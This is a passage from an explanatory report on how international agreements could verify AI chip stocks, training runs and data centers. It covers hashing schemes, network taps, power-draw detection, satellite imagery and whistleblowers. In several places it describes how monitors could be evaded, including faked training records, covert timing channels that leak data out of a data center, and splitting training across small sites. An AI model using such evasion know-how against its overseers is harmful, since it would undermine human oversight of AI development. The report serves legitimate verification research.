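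*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government registers. Chipmakers know roughly how many chips they have shipped, so a census could at least produce a total. Tracing the chips through years of resale would be much harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to start identifying stockpiles now and to limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent compute from cloud companies instead.

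### Smuggling

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is very uncertain because researchers have to infer it from the smuggling schemes, more than ten in all, that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Under the assumptions in the example, 450,000 chips running together could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, which is more than the highest proposed ceiling.

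A register would identify the last known owner of each missing chip, who would then have to explain what happened to it. This would not physically prevent smuggling, but it should make smuggling riskier and more expensive. Feldgoise expects no more than that from location checks.

Unlike American export controls, an international register would also rely on the current holders of smuggled chips to declare them, since China would presumably be a member. The holders would have good reason not to, because a declaration could expose their suppliers to prosecution. An amnesty for chips that changed hands before the register began might lead holders to declare many of them, but it would be a major concession for the United States.

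### Which chips count?

Al Ramiah and colleagues would define a high-performance AI chip using standard tests such as MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware trains and runs AI models. An international working group would set the cutoff. They suggest members including the US standards agency NIST, European trade officials, and the governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China is not on the list, although it makes its own AI chips and a global register would be of little use without it.

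A high cutoff keeps the register small, but it gives companies a reason to design chips that fall just below it. It will also become less effective as developers learn to do more with less compute. Aarne and Petrie favor a comparatively low cutoff for data center chips. They argue that the records would cost little to keep, and that governments could extend oversight to weaker chips later if those turned out to be dangerous. A low cutoff is probably the better choice, provided that inspectors concentrate on large holdings and do not investigate every university laboratory.

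Even a low cutoff would probably leave out the graphics cards in ordinary gaming computers. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards and general-purpose processors from their analysis and leave open whether anyone could use enough of them to break an agreement.

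## How could a body check what a declared data center computes?

A monitoring body could learn from a register that a company keeps 100,000 AI chips in a certain building, but not what the chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or simulate the climate. Inspectors could find out by reading the company's code and data, but few companies would allow that, and armed forces would be even less willing. Most published schemes are therefore designed to let inspectors confirm facts about a computation without seeing its contents.

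### Fingerprints and training records

Shavit (2023) proposed the first detailed scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a 2022 language model. The scheme aims to detect training runs that break an agreed rule, such as a limit on total compute or a ban on certain training data, even when a government is breaking the rule.

The scheme relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can work backward from the hash to the file or, in practice, find a different file with the same hash. A developer who hands over a hash therefore commits to the file's contents without revealing them. If inspectors see the file later, they can tell whether it has changed.

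The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the model's weights (another word for its parameters) from the chip's memory. The copy goes into the developer's own storage. Its hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random, because otherwise the developer could load fake weights just before each copy.

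2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the code and settings, the training data in order, and copies of the model from various stages. The inspectors receive only hashes of this material.

3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register and examine them, either at the data center or at a neutral site. They confirm each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

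4. For each stored hash, the developer has to produce a matching training record. Selected parts of the record go into a "trusted cluster", a set of chips with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster starts from one saved copy of the model, repeats the next stretch of training, and compares the result with the next saved copy. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original.

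5. If the record seems genuine, the cluster tests whether the run followed the rules.

The inspectors take away hashes, serial numbers and a verdict. The weights, data and settings stay with the developer, except for whatever goes into the trusted cluster. This exception is large because testing a finished model requires loading all of its weights. A neutral third party could run the cluster, or the developer and the inspectors could oversee it together, but the developer would still have to trust the cluster with extremely valuable weights.

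### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

The sampling calculation for missing chips also works here, because a single chip can expose a large training run. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

When *f* is 1 percent, 299 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the chips, whether the owner has 10,000 chips or 10 million.

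In Shavit's scheme, a chip is useful as evidence only if it saved a copy of the weights during the run. If it saves *r* copies a day on average, the chance that it saves at least one in *t* days is 1 − e^(−*rt*). The chance of missing the run becomes:

(1 − *f* × (1 − e^(−*rt*)))ⁿ

Shavit assumes that each chip saves one copy every ten days on average. Over 30 days, a chip then has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one, which raises the number of checks needed from 299 to 314.

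The fraction *f* depends on the size of the run and the size of the owner's stock. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would keep just over 300 H100s busy for a year at top speed, which is nearly a third of a stock of 1,000 chips but a tiny part of a stock of 10 million. Shavit calculates the number of checks for a 90 percent chance of detection:

| H100s in the owner's stock | Checks per year for a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP | Checks per year for a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
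|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | Too few chips to finish the run in a year |
| 100,000 | 771 | 60 |
| 10 million | 77,200 | 6,020 |

An international body would probably have to treat all of a country's chips, or even all of the world's, as one stock, because a government could order several firms to contribute a few chips each to a training run. Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere on Earth would take about 232,000 chip checks a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the body would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips, so it might need more. But a body that looked only for runs ten times larger would need about a tenth as many inspectors.

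A cheater would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip would then go through more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that using fewer chips reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Spreading the run over more chips makes detection more likely.

The guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the legal limit, because weights from before a run crossed the limit do not show that the developer continued past it. A body could compensate by halving the limit it uses in its calculations.

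### Faked records and exempt chips

All of this assumes that inspectors can recognize a false training record, which was far from certain in 2023. Shavit adapted the idea from "proof of learning", a method for showing that a developer trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool that method. A cheating government would be harder to catch than the impostors that proof of learning was meant to stop, because it would know the true record and might be willing to use more compute on the fake than on the original run.

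Shavit suggests several defenses. Developers could be required to start every run from weights produced by a known random generator, to stop them from passing off one long run as several short ones. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret. Developers could also log a hash of their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will save. It is not obvious how to extend this last defense to reinforcement learning, in which a model can generate much of its training data during the run. This is a serious drawback because reinforcement learning is now an important part of training frontier models.

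Exemptions may be an even bigger problem. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Firmware also can't easily distinguish training a model from unrelated work such as climate research, so Shavit would exempt some chips from logging. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the owner allowed inspectors to monitor. An owner with a million chips as fast as an H100 and a 10 percent exemption would have 100,000 unmonitored chips. At 40 percent utilization, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than half the compute used to train Grok 4.

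### Access as a substitute for technology

Shavit's scheme needs new firmware and secure chips. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers what governments could do without them. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects powerful AI to kill everyone if companies build it under current conditions. The report uses three policy goals as test cases: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that an evaluation tested the right model.

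The report's most useful finding is that physical access can often replace immature technology. Chips that report their own location need better protection against owners who extract their secret keys. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras without that protection, and MIRI's *Summary* of the report says they could start almost immediately. The drawback is mainly political, because a government has to let foreign inspectors into its data centers. Ansari adds that inspections are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Ansari cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's creators consider this level infeasible for now.

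Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting" to rule out a large training run. A data center logs what its chips do, and inspectors check a sample of the entries by rerunning the work in a data center both sides trust. The owner then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

A data center with 10,000 chips as fast as an H100 provides 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40 percent utilization, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 6.9 million of them. To rule out an undeclared run of that size, the owner would have to account for at least 68 percent of the chip-hours. If ten such data centers could work together on one run, their owners would have to account for about 97 percent. Scher and Thiergart expect methods for spreading a run over several sites to improve, so even small data centers may need accurate logs.

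Another option is to limit the connections between chips, which requires no access to code. Chips in a training run have to exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust the model, while a chatbot's answers are only text. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and physical monitoring to make sure nobody added a faster cable. This approach protects trade secrets well because inspectors check only the wiring, but better methods of training over slow connections would make it less effective.

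Companies have also started selling more chips specialized for inference. MIRI warns that a determined government might still manage to train models on them, and MIRI would prefer chips deliberately designed to be incapable of training.

A more ambitious design places a small secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with, and its enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. One version might work with existing chips.

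To evaluate a model, both governments could approve the test code and run it in a protected part of a chip that hides the model from the tester and the test data from the developer. Hashes could show that the tested model is the one the developer trained or released. This would solve only part of the problem because, according to MIRI, evaluators cannot keep up with the abilities of frontier models as of 2026.

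Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more optimistic and thinks inspectors can verify the amount of compute and its division between training and inference now or in the near future. The views differ partly because the board includes audits that require "some access and trust", whereas Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat.

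### A neutral data center

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also plan for a hostile government. They deliberately make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
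- Treaties may have to cover that secret work too.

Under these assumptions a treaty could not exempt small sites or military ones, and inspectors could not simply read the logs.

In this scheme, equipment in the owner's data center hashes the data and code in each computation and sends the hashes to the verifier, the rival government or international body that wants proof. Later, the owner supplies the original data to a neutral data center that both sides help build and guard. Computers there check that the data matches the hashes, run the verifier's tests, give the result to both sides, and then delete the data. The verifier can keep its tests secret, which makes it harder for the owner to prepare for them.

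The hashes could come from the AI chips. Recent Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", which hides data even from the machine's operator and can prove what code is running. But in the H100 generation, Nvidia did not design this feature to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and a government that controls the building has plenty of opportunity to attempt one.

The alternative is to put narrow-purpose hardware on the network cables. It would keep a full copy of the traffic for the owner and send only hashes to the verifier. Copying and hashing traffic is much simpler than training a model, so rivals could produce the hardware together in an older chip factory. They could not easily check a finished AI chip, because nobody can verify its entire structure without destroying it. Chips within a group exchange too much data to record, so the hardware would sit at the boundary of each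 group and of the data center as a whole.

The owner would still run its own data center. Inspectors would do most of their work during installation, then return for equipment changes, random checks or challenge inspections. Between visits, cameras and other sensors would monitor for tampering.

Harack and colleagues also describe an optional lock on finished models. It would encrypt a model with two keys, one from the developer and one from the verifier, so the developer could not use the model until the verifier released its key. This would give developers a strong reason to cooperate, but it would also let a rival government delay a valuable product, which might make the lock one of the least popular parts of the scheme.

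The scheme cannot by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, since an AI system could send or receive hidden data through them. This is a serious gap because many AI systems now routinely browse the web and use other software. Security is another gap. Harack and colleagues note that nobody believes any civilian AI data center can withstand a serious attack by a government with strong hacking abilities. The neutral data center would need stronger security than any of these centers because it would hold secrets from several countries.

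### A system for existing data centers

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes a system that engineers could add to existing data centers. It should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. This is a MIRI working paper, and Cankaya invites corrections.

Cankaya proposes that each side use its own computers and check the other's results, rather than try to build a chip that both sides trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter, which is made of fused glass fibers that send the same light to two places.

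A customer's question to a chatbot would go through the system as follows:

1. The question enters the data center and the answer leaves through the same cable. A device called a network tap, which the verifier trusts, calculates hashes of all the traffic without interpreting it.

2. The hashes leave through a fiber with a splitter, so the owner sees exactly what the verifier receives. The owner calculates the same hashes independently to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.

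3. The owner stores the original traffic and a list of what each part of it was.

4. The verifier later chooses some hashes at random. The owner sends the matching traffic to a sealed auditing area inside the same data center, which might be as small as three server racks.

5. At least three separate computer systems repeat the work and check whether it followed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list. The owner trusts one system, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.

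6. The verdict leaves the auditing area only if all the systems agree.

The confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form, which is an advantage over a neutral data center. But the auditing area contains a rival's computers working directly on model weights and customer data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits there could matter. A malicious computer could leak one bit by causing a disagreement on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

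*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for the tap. A cheating owner could hide messages in the timing of network packets or in the technical labels attached to them. The tap therefore changes the timing and replaces many of the labels with random values that neither side can choose alone. Developing a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

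The tap is meant to stop the results of a secret computation from getting out, but it does not directly prevent the computation. An owner might try to send the results another way, such as by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such hidden signals below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But that rate is enough to carry about 125 characters of text a second, so a secret model inside the data center could still answer questions for someone outside. The limit is therefore much better at preventing the theft or secret export of a model than at preventing its use.

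### Sampling records instead of chips

Checking a record takes much less work than having an inspector examine a chip, so the verifier can do far more checks. Cankaya calculates that 3,000 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching an owner who misreports 0.1 percent of records. In a data center with 200,000 chips as fast as an H100, 0.1 percent of a year's computing at 40 percent utilization is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would exceed the strictest proposed cap on training runs, 10²⁴ FLOP, but none of the others. The comparison assumes that every record represents the same amount of computing, and an owner who wanted to cheat would try to make that assumption false.

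The checks work only if the auditing computers can reproduce the original output exactly. AI chips round numbers as they add them, so a different order of addition can change the result slightly. Cankaya proposes that the owner log details such as the chip type, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction on a model with 4 billion parameters, but the software is still inefficient.

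Training is harder to monitor than inference. The chips that serve a chatbot can work in groups of a few hundred, so a monitor can tap each group's outside connection. A training run may need a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the much busier connections inside it. This is an important limitation for any body meant mainly to enforce a cap on training.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement about data without revealing the data, might eventually make the auditing area unnecessary. In the test that Cankaya cites, one older Nvidia chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a single text correctly. A verifier could check a random sample of requests instead of all of them. For a data center with 200,000 chips serving a model of that size, 100 extra chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed,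 the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.03 percent of requests broke the rules. Larger models would need more chips, and the proofs do not yet reproduce the rounding in the chips' arithmetic.

A check could fail because of faulty equipment or a software error, not only because the owner had cheated. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure that gradually reveals more information until they know the cause, but does not specify the details.

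### What exists already?

| Scheme | Who operates the equipment | Available now | Still research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Developers run the chips. A neutral party or both sides run the trusted cluster | Chip inspections; some of the necessary security features | Logging firmware; reliable detection of faked records; trusted clusters |
| Scher and Thiergart | Owners keep the logs. Inspectors visit and install cameras | Chip counts and cameras | Secure processors for AI chips; trusted data centers; reliable evaluations |
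| Harack and colleagues | Owners run their own data centers. Both sides oversee the neutral one | Confidential computing; hashes; most monitoring methods | Network hardware at scale; the neutral data center; defenses against the best government hackers |
| Cankaya | The owner, the verifier and a third party each supply computers for the auditing area | Optical splitters; ordinary network taps, which stock exchanges already use | A complete tap; the auditing area; efficient reproduction; cheap defenses against hidden signals |

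Governments that wanted to begin soon would probably have to rely on inspectors, cameras and limits on connections between chips. These methods reveal little about what a model is for, but they could make a large secret training run much harder. Hashes and repeated computations would provide stronger evidence later, if engineers could show that they withstand determined attacks.

Every scheme also depends on knowing where the chips are. In an online discussion of Cankaya's paper, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that the system would fail if a government and its companies could build data centers without the verifier's knowledge. The person who replied agreed and described the possible solutions as more political than technical.

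## Could a network detect undeclared AI computing from outside?

The nuclear test ban's sensors can detect a secret explosion because no tester can keep the ground from shaking. A secret data center also has effects that its owner can't suppress. It releases nearly all the electricity it uses as heat, and it needs builders, chip suppliers and staff. But many lawful buildings have the same effects.

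### Ten methods, five of which need no permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data center. A country can use five of them without the suspected country's consent: remote sensing (mostly satellite images), energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three require the suspected country to allow inspections of data centers, chip factories or AI developers. The other two require chips that report their location or forbidden uses.

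Wasil and colleagues call the list a starting point and leave the misuse of finished models to later research. A network that watched from outside would have to rely on the five methods that need no consent. The table splits them into six signals:

| Signal | What it reveals | What imitates it | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, rough size and stage of construction | Warehouses; ordinary cloud data centers | Governments, companies and research groups |
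| Heat | Whether a site is running | Cryptocurrency mines, steelworks, cement plants | Owners of thermal satellites and their customers |
| Grid power | Rough size and changes in load | Factories; scientific supercomputers | Power companies; foreign intelligence agencies |
| Construction and equipment purchases | Planned size, timing and sometimes the owner | Lawful data centers | Permit offices, banks, suppliers |
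| Chip shipments | Roughly how many chips a country has | Lawful imports | Customs authorities; trade analysts |
| Insiders | Location, purpose and the work itself | Mistaken or malicious reports | Governments, journalists or a monitoring body |

### Satellite images and heat

Epoch AI's public list of large AI data centers is a useful test of how much outsiders can find. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, then use that to estimate the power use and the probable number of chips. Epoch AI believes that about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

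On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's list covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. A government could probably do better, since Epoch AI concentrates on big sites and on the United States. But most of the companies Epoch AI follows aren't hiding, an advantage a treaty monitor would lack. Epoch AI often learns of a site from an announcement or a news story and only then looks for images. It learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, for example. It has also found sites by chance, as when analysts looking for a Meta site in Ohio came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

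The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report by a contributor to Epoch AI's project, describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, partly because of their cost. Analysts need a resolution of about 50 centimeters to recognize the main features, and commercial prices start at roughly $15 per square kilometer. Imaging an area the size of China (9.6 million square kilometers) once would cost at least $144 million. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are much coarser, but they show cleared land and new buildings, so a monitor could use them to decide where to look more closely.

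Images are better for checking a company's claims about a known site. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35.

Some buildings show few outward signs of the computing inside. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. A government could also build underground to hide a data center.

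An underground data center would still give off heat. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, a sales page for investors, advertises satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 meters that show when a data center's cooling starts up. If they work as advertised, these images could reveal whether a finished building is in use, but not what it is used for. Ordinary images are poor at showing whether a building is in use. Steel and cement plants also give off plenty of heat, and SatVu plans to monitor them in the same way, according to DataCentreNews UK.

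Wasil and colleagues also warn that an owner could pump the heat into a large body of water. In a river carrying 2,000 cubic meters a second, the heat from 100,000 H100s would raise the temperature by less than 0.02 degrees Celsius once it had mixed in. A satellite might still spot a warm patch near the outlet, but the signal would be far weaker than that from a row of hot chillers.

### Electricity

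The largest data centers use too much power for a grid operator to overlook. Epoch AI compares sites under 50 megawatts to a small city such as Albany, New York, and sites over 1,000 megawatts to San Diego. A foreign government, however, would need to steal the grid data or install its own meters. An owner could also avoid the grid by putting the data center inside a power plant. Wasil and colleagues think an analyst could convert a site's energy use into a rough FLOP total, but they call the method unproven.

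A monitor can learn little about what a site is computing from its total power use, even if the figure is accurate. Ansari points out that climate simulation, molecular modeling and financial modeling can all look like AI training. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that over an hour, training resembles any large, steady industrial load. Within seconds, though, a site's power use can fall from nearly full to 20 or 25 percent and recover. An electricity bill would not show these changes, so a monitor needs a fast meter to detect them.

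Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested how much a very fast meter can reveal. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100, and took ten million readings a second. Their main data set has 930 five-second recordings of the chip training or running 17 openly available language models, doing various non-AI tasks, or sitting idle.

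A classifier then sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models that Gargiulo and Kulp had left out of its training data. Training stood out mainly because it includes a step that inference lacks, in which the chip updates the model's parameters. The chip spends much of that step waiting for its memory, so its power use briefly dips.

They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained only on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the disguises. The fourth mixed inference with updates to a small part of the model, and the classifier detected 48 to 88 percent of those recordings. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised that figure to at least 98 percent.

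These are good results, but they come from one chip and fairly small models, with at most 21 billion parameters. An auditor would also need physical access to the hardware, and probably a permanent presence on site, so the method could help check a declared data center but could not find a hidden one.

A meter on a data center's main supply would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for the rhythm of a large training run, in which chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second. The program follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. With only two meter readings a second, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. All the power data was simulated, because companies do not share measurements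 of whole facilities.

Each test covers only five minutes, so a lawful data center would go through 288 tests a day. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the results of many tests, which lowers the rate to roughly 0.1 percent for a whole day.

Varying the amount of work between pauses was the only one of the eight methods tested that hid the rhythm well. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute tests, but the program still caught 87 percent of runs within a day. In a small experiment, this method also nearly doubled the computation a developer needed for the same result. A more basic problem is that other work, such as inference on a large batch of stored requests, can also have the regular rhythm that the program detects.

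Power readings are worse at showing how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest hidden workload that the readings could not rule out. With Nvidia A100 chips, that workload was 116 percent of the declared machine's capacity in the worst case, so the readings alone set no useful limit. Under the strictest conditions, which let a verifier rerun the declared work, the figure fell to about 6 percent.

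### Construction, purchases and chip shipments

Outside observers can use construction records in countries that publish them. American data centers normally need air quality permits for their backup generators, and Epoch AI uses these permits to learn how many generators a site has and how powerful they are. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it found six sources on power capacity, including permits, chip counts and cooling equipment, which gave estimates from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Together, the sources support a much better judgment than any one of them alone, but a secret military site would be unlikely to file public permits.

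Financial records could help where permits don't exist. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag suspected money laundering. But buyers could hide behind shell companies, and many purchases would be lawful. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* (AML stands for anti-money laundering), proposes combining purchases with public data on permits, shipping, hiring, and electricity and water use. Its author calls the idea very raw, but the basic reasoning is sound, because a company with no known business that buys generators, leases land and hires data center technicians is more suspicious than one that does any of these things alone.

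Customs data can show that a country has more chips than its declared data centers could need. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that combines trade and domestic production figures to estimate where the world's AI chips are. Such totals don't show where in a country the chips are, and they miss smuggled chips. They are least reliable for a country that makes its own chips, because those chips don't appear in foreign customs records. For China, a monitor would need production records from inside the country.

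### Insiders

A person who works on a secret project can reveal what its computers are doing, which satellites cannot. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors listed in papers about three models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many construction workers and suppliers.

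Suppose that everyone who knows about a project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. With 287 people, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 0.94

With 20 people, the chance that at least one reveals the secret is only 18 percent. A government could therefore protect a secret by keeping the team small, which would be easier if AI did more of the engineering. The government could also frighten everyone at once, and their decisions about whether to talk would then no longer be independent.

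Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards, legal protection and anonymous channels for whistleblowers. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Baker and colleagues add regular in-person meetings between verifiers and staff, because a government might block other contact. These meetings would work only for people the verifier knows about.

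Insiders can also lie or misunderstand what they have seen, so somebody has to check their reports. Intelligence agencies may be able to check them, but they often can't share their evidence without exposing a source. A monitoring body might then have to either act on a claim it couldn't explain to its members or do nothing.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. A verifier must confirm that declared computing took place as described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centers did no other large-scale work, and that no large undeclared data centers exist. A sensible cheater will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so even excellent checks on declared sites would achieve little if hidden sites were easy to build.

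They then propose six layers of verification. Each is a set of methods that could, if everything worked, perform all four tasks on its own:

1. Security features in AI chips, which record what the chips do.
2. Network taps on the connections between chips.
3. Analog sensors such as power meters, along with separate computers that repeat some of the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programs.
5. Interviews with staff.
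6. National intelligence, including spies and intercepted communications.

Only national intelligence is really a way to monitor from outside. The three technical layers need the suspected state's cooperation and years of further work. For hidden data centers, they depend on controlling the chips, either by tracing them from the factory onward or by designing equipment that blocks forbidden computing. Interviews also need the state's cooperation, and whistleblower programs work much better with it.

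Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, along with open sources, supplier records and inspections of suspicious sites, because a determined state could get around each of them. These methods are still useful because a state that evades one may expose itself to another. For example, a state that put a data center under water to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience building such centers, and an employee could reveal the project.

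### How weak detectors combine

Nobody has measured how often these methods would catch a real cheater, so the percentages here are invented. Suppose that a network uses six methods, each with a 30 percent chance of detecting a hidden data center. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

Now suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the cheater has a single trick that defeats all six. It might have a military base with its own power station, domestic chips and a staff that never leaves. The chance of detection becomes:

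0.75 × 0.88 ≈ 0.66

Even a hundred more methods could not raise the chance of detection above 75 percent if the same trick defeated them too. One method that the trick did not affect would help more than all of them. Independence between methods therefore matters a great deal, so it makes sense for Baker and colleagues to combine hardware with people.

False alarms also add up. If each of the six methods wrongly flags 5 percent of lawful sites, about 26 percent of those sites will be flagged by at least one method. A monitoring body could reduce false alarms to about 3 percent by waiting until two methods agree, but in the version without a shared trick, this would reduce detection from 88 to 58 percent. The better choice depends on what follows an alarm, because a body that only requests information can accept many more mistakes than one that imposes sanctions.

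### Training spread over many small sites

Searching for sites works best when a developer keeps all its chips in one place, but developers are getting better at training models across several sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that draws 138 megawatts in one building would draw less than 3 megawatts per site if split among 50. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many data centers under 100 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists limits its analysis to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, partly because smaller ones can fit into existing buildings.

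Dividing a run among small sites gives a monitor more chances to find something. If a network had a 40 percent chance of finding the single large site, its chance of finding each small one would have to fall below about 1 percent for the cheater to benefit. It easily could, because the buildings are so ordinary. Finding one would also prove very little, since a 3-megawatt site with 2,000 chips might belong to a university or a bank.

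Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and checks on chips' chain of custody to keep working after this change, since neither depends on the size of a building. National totals from customs and factory records should also remain useful, because moving chips doesn't change how many there are. If a cheater could train a dangerous model on thousands of consumer devices, tracking AI chips would no longer help. The remaining hope would be that such a large network would need many accomplices.

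### How close is the likeness to seismic monitoring?

Detecting a very large data center is fairly similar to detecting an explosion. In both cases, distant sensors pick up physical effects that the people responsible can't fully suppress, and analysts work out where those effects came from. Data centers are easier in one way, because monitors that miss one can look again later. An explosion is over in moments, but a data center usually takes 18 to 30 months to plan and build, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and then stays where it is.

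AI data centers are also harder to monitor than nuclear tests because they are legal and common. A nuclear explosion is a breach wherever it happens, whereas a newly discovered data center is a breach only if its owner should have declared it and did not. The network would therefore need a reliable register of declared data centers to identify breaches. Small sites add to the difficulty, since a cheater could split a training run among them and still get a useful model.

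Determining what a site computes is a different problem, and the comparison with nuclear test monitoring mostly fails there. AI training has no obvious equivalent of the radioactive gas that can prove an explosion was nuclear. The closest is the rhythm of its power use, but other work can imitate that, and a verifier would need a fast meter on the right cable to measure it, so the best evidence from outside would come from people.

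The test ban's good record also doesn't guarantee that a similar network would work for AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, including the IMS, but those systems had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Some weaker earlier systems did fail. An AI network that relied on satellites and trade data would probably be more like those earlier systems at first. A monitoring body could use it to identify buildings to investigate, but would usually need inspectors to determine whether they held undeclared AI computing.

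## What would an agency enforcing a limit on training runs do?

Several designs would limit the size of training runs and set up an international agency to enforce the limit. The most complete is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that MIRI published in November 2025. Its fifteen articles would stop countries from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do so safely. The drafters think getting to that point could take decades.

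An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The earlier text already included best-guess numbers to make it more concrete. It relied on a powerful central authority, whereas the November draft leaves most of the checking to the United States and China. The drafters also added a list of approved training techniques. They kept the same FLOP limits in MIRI's May 2026 summary and in a conference paper that July.

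### Who would decide?

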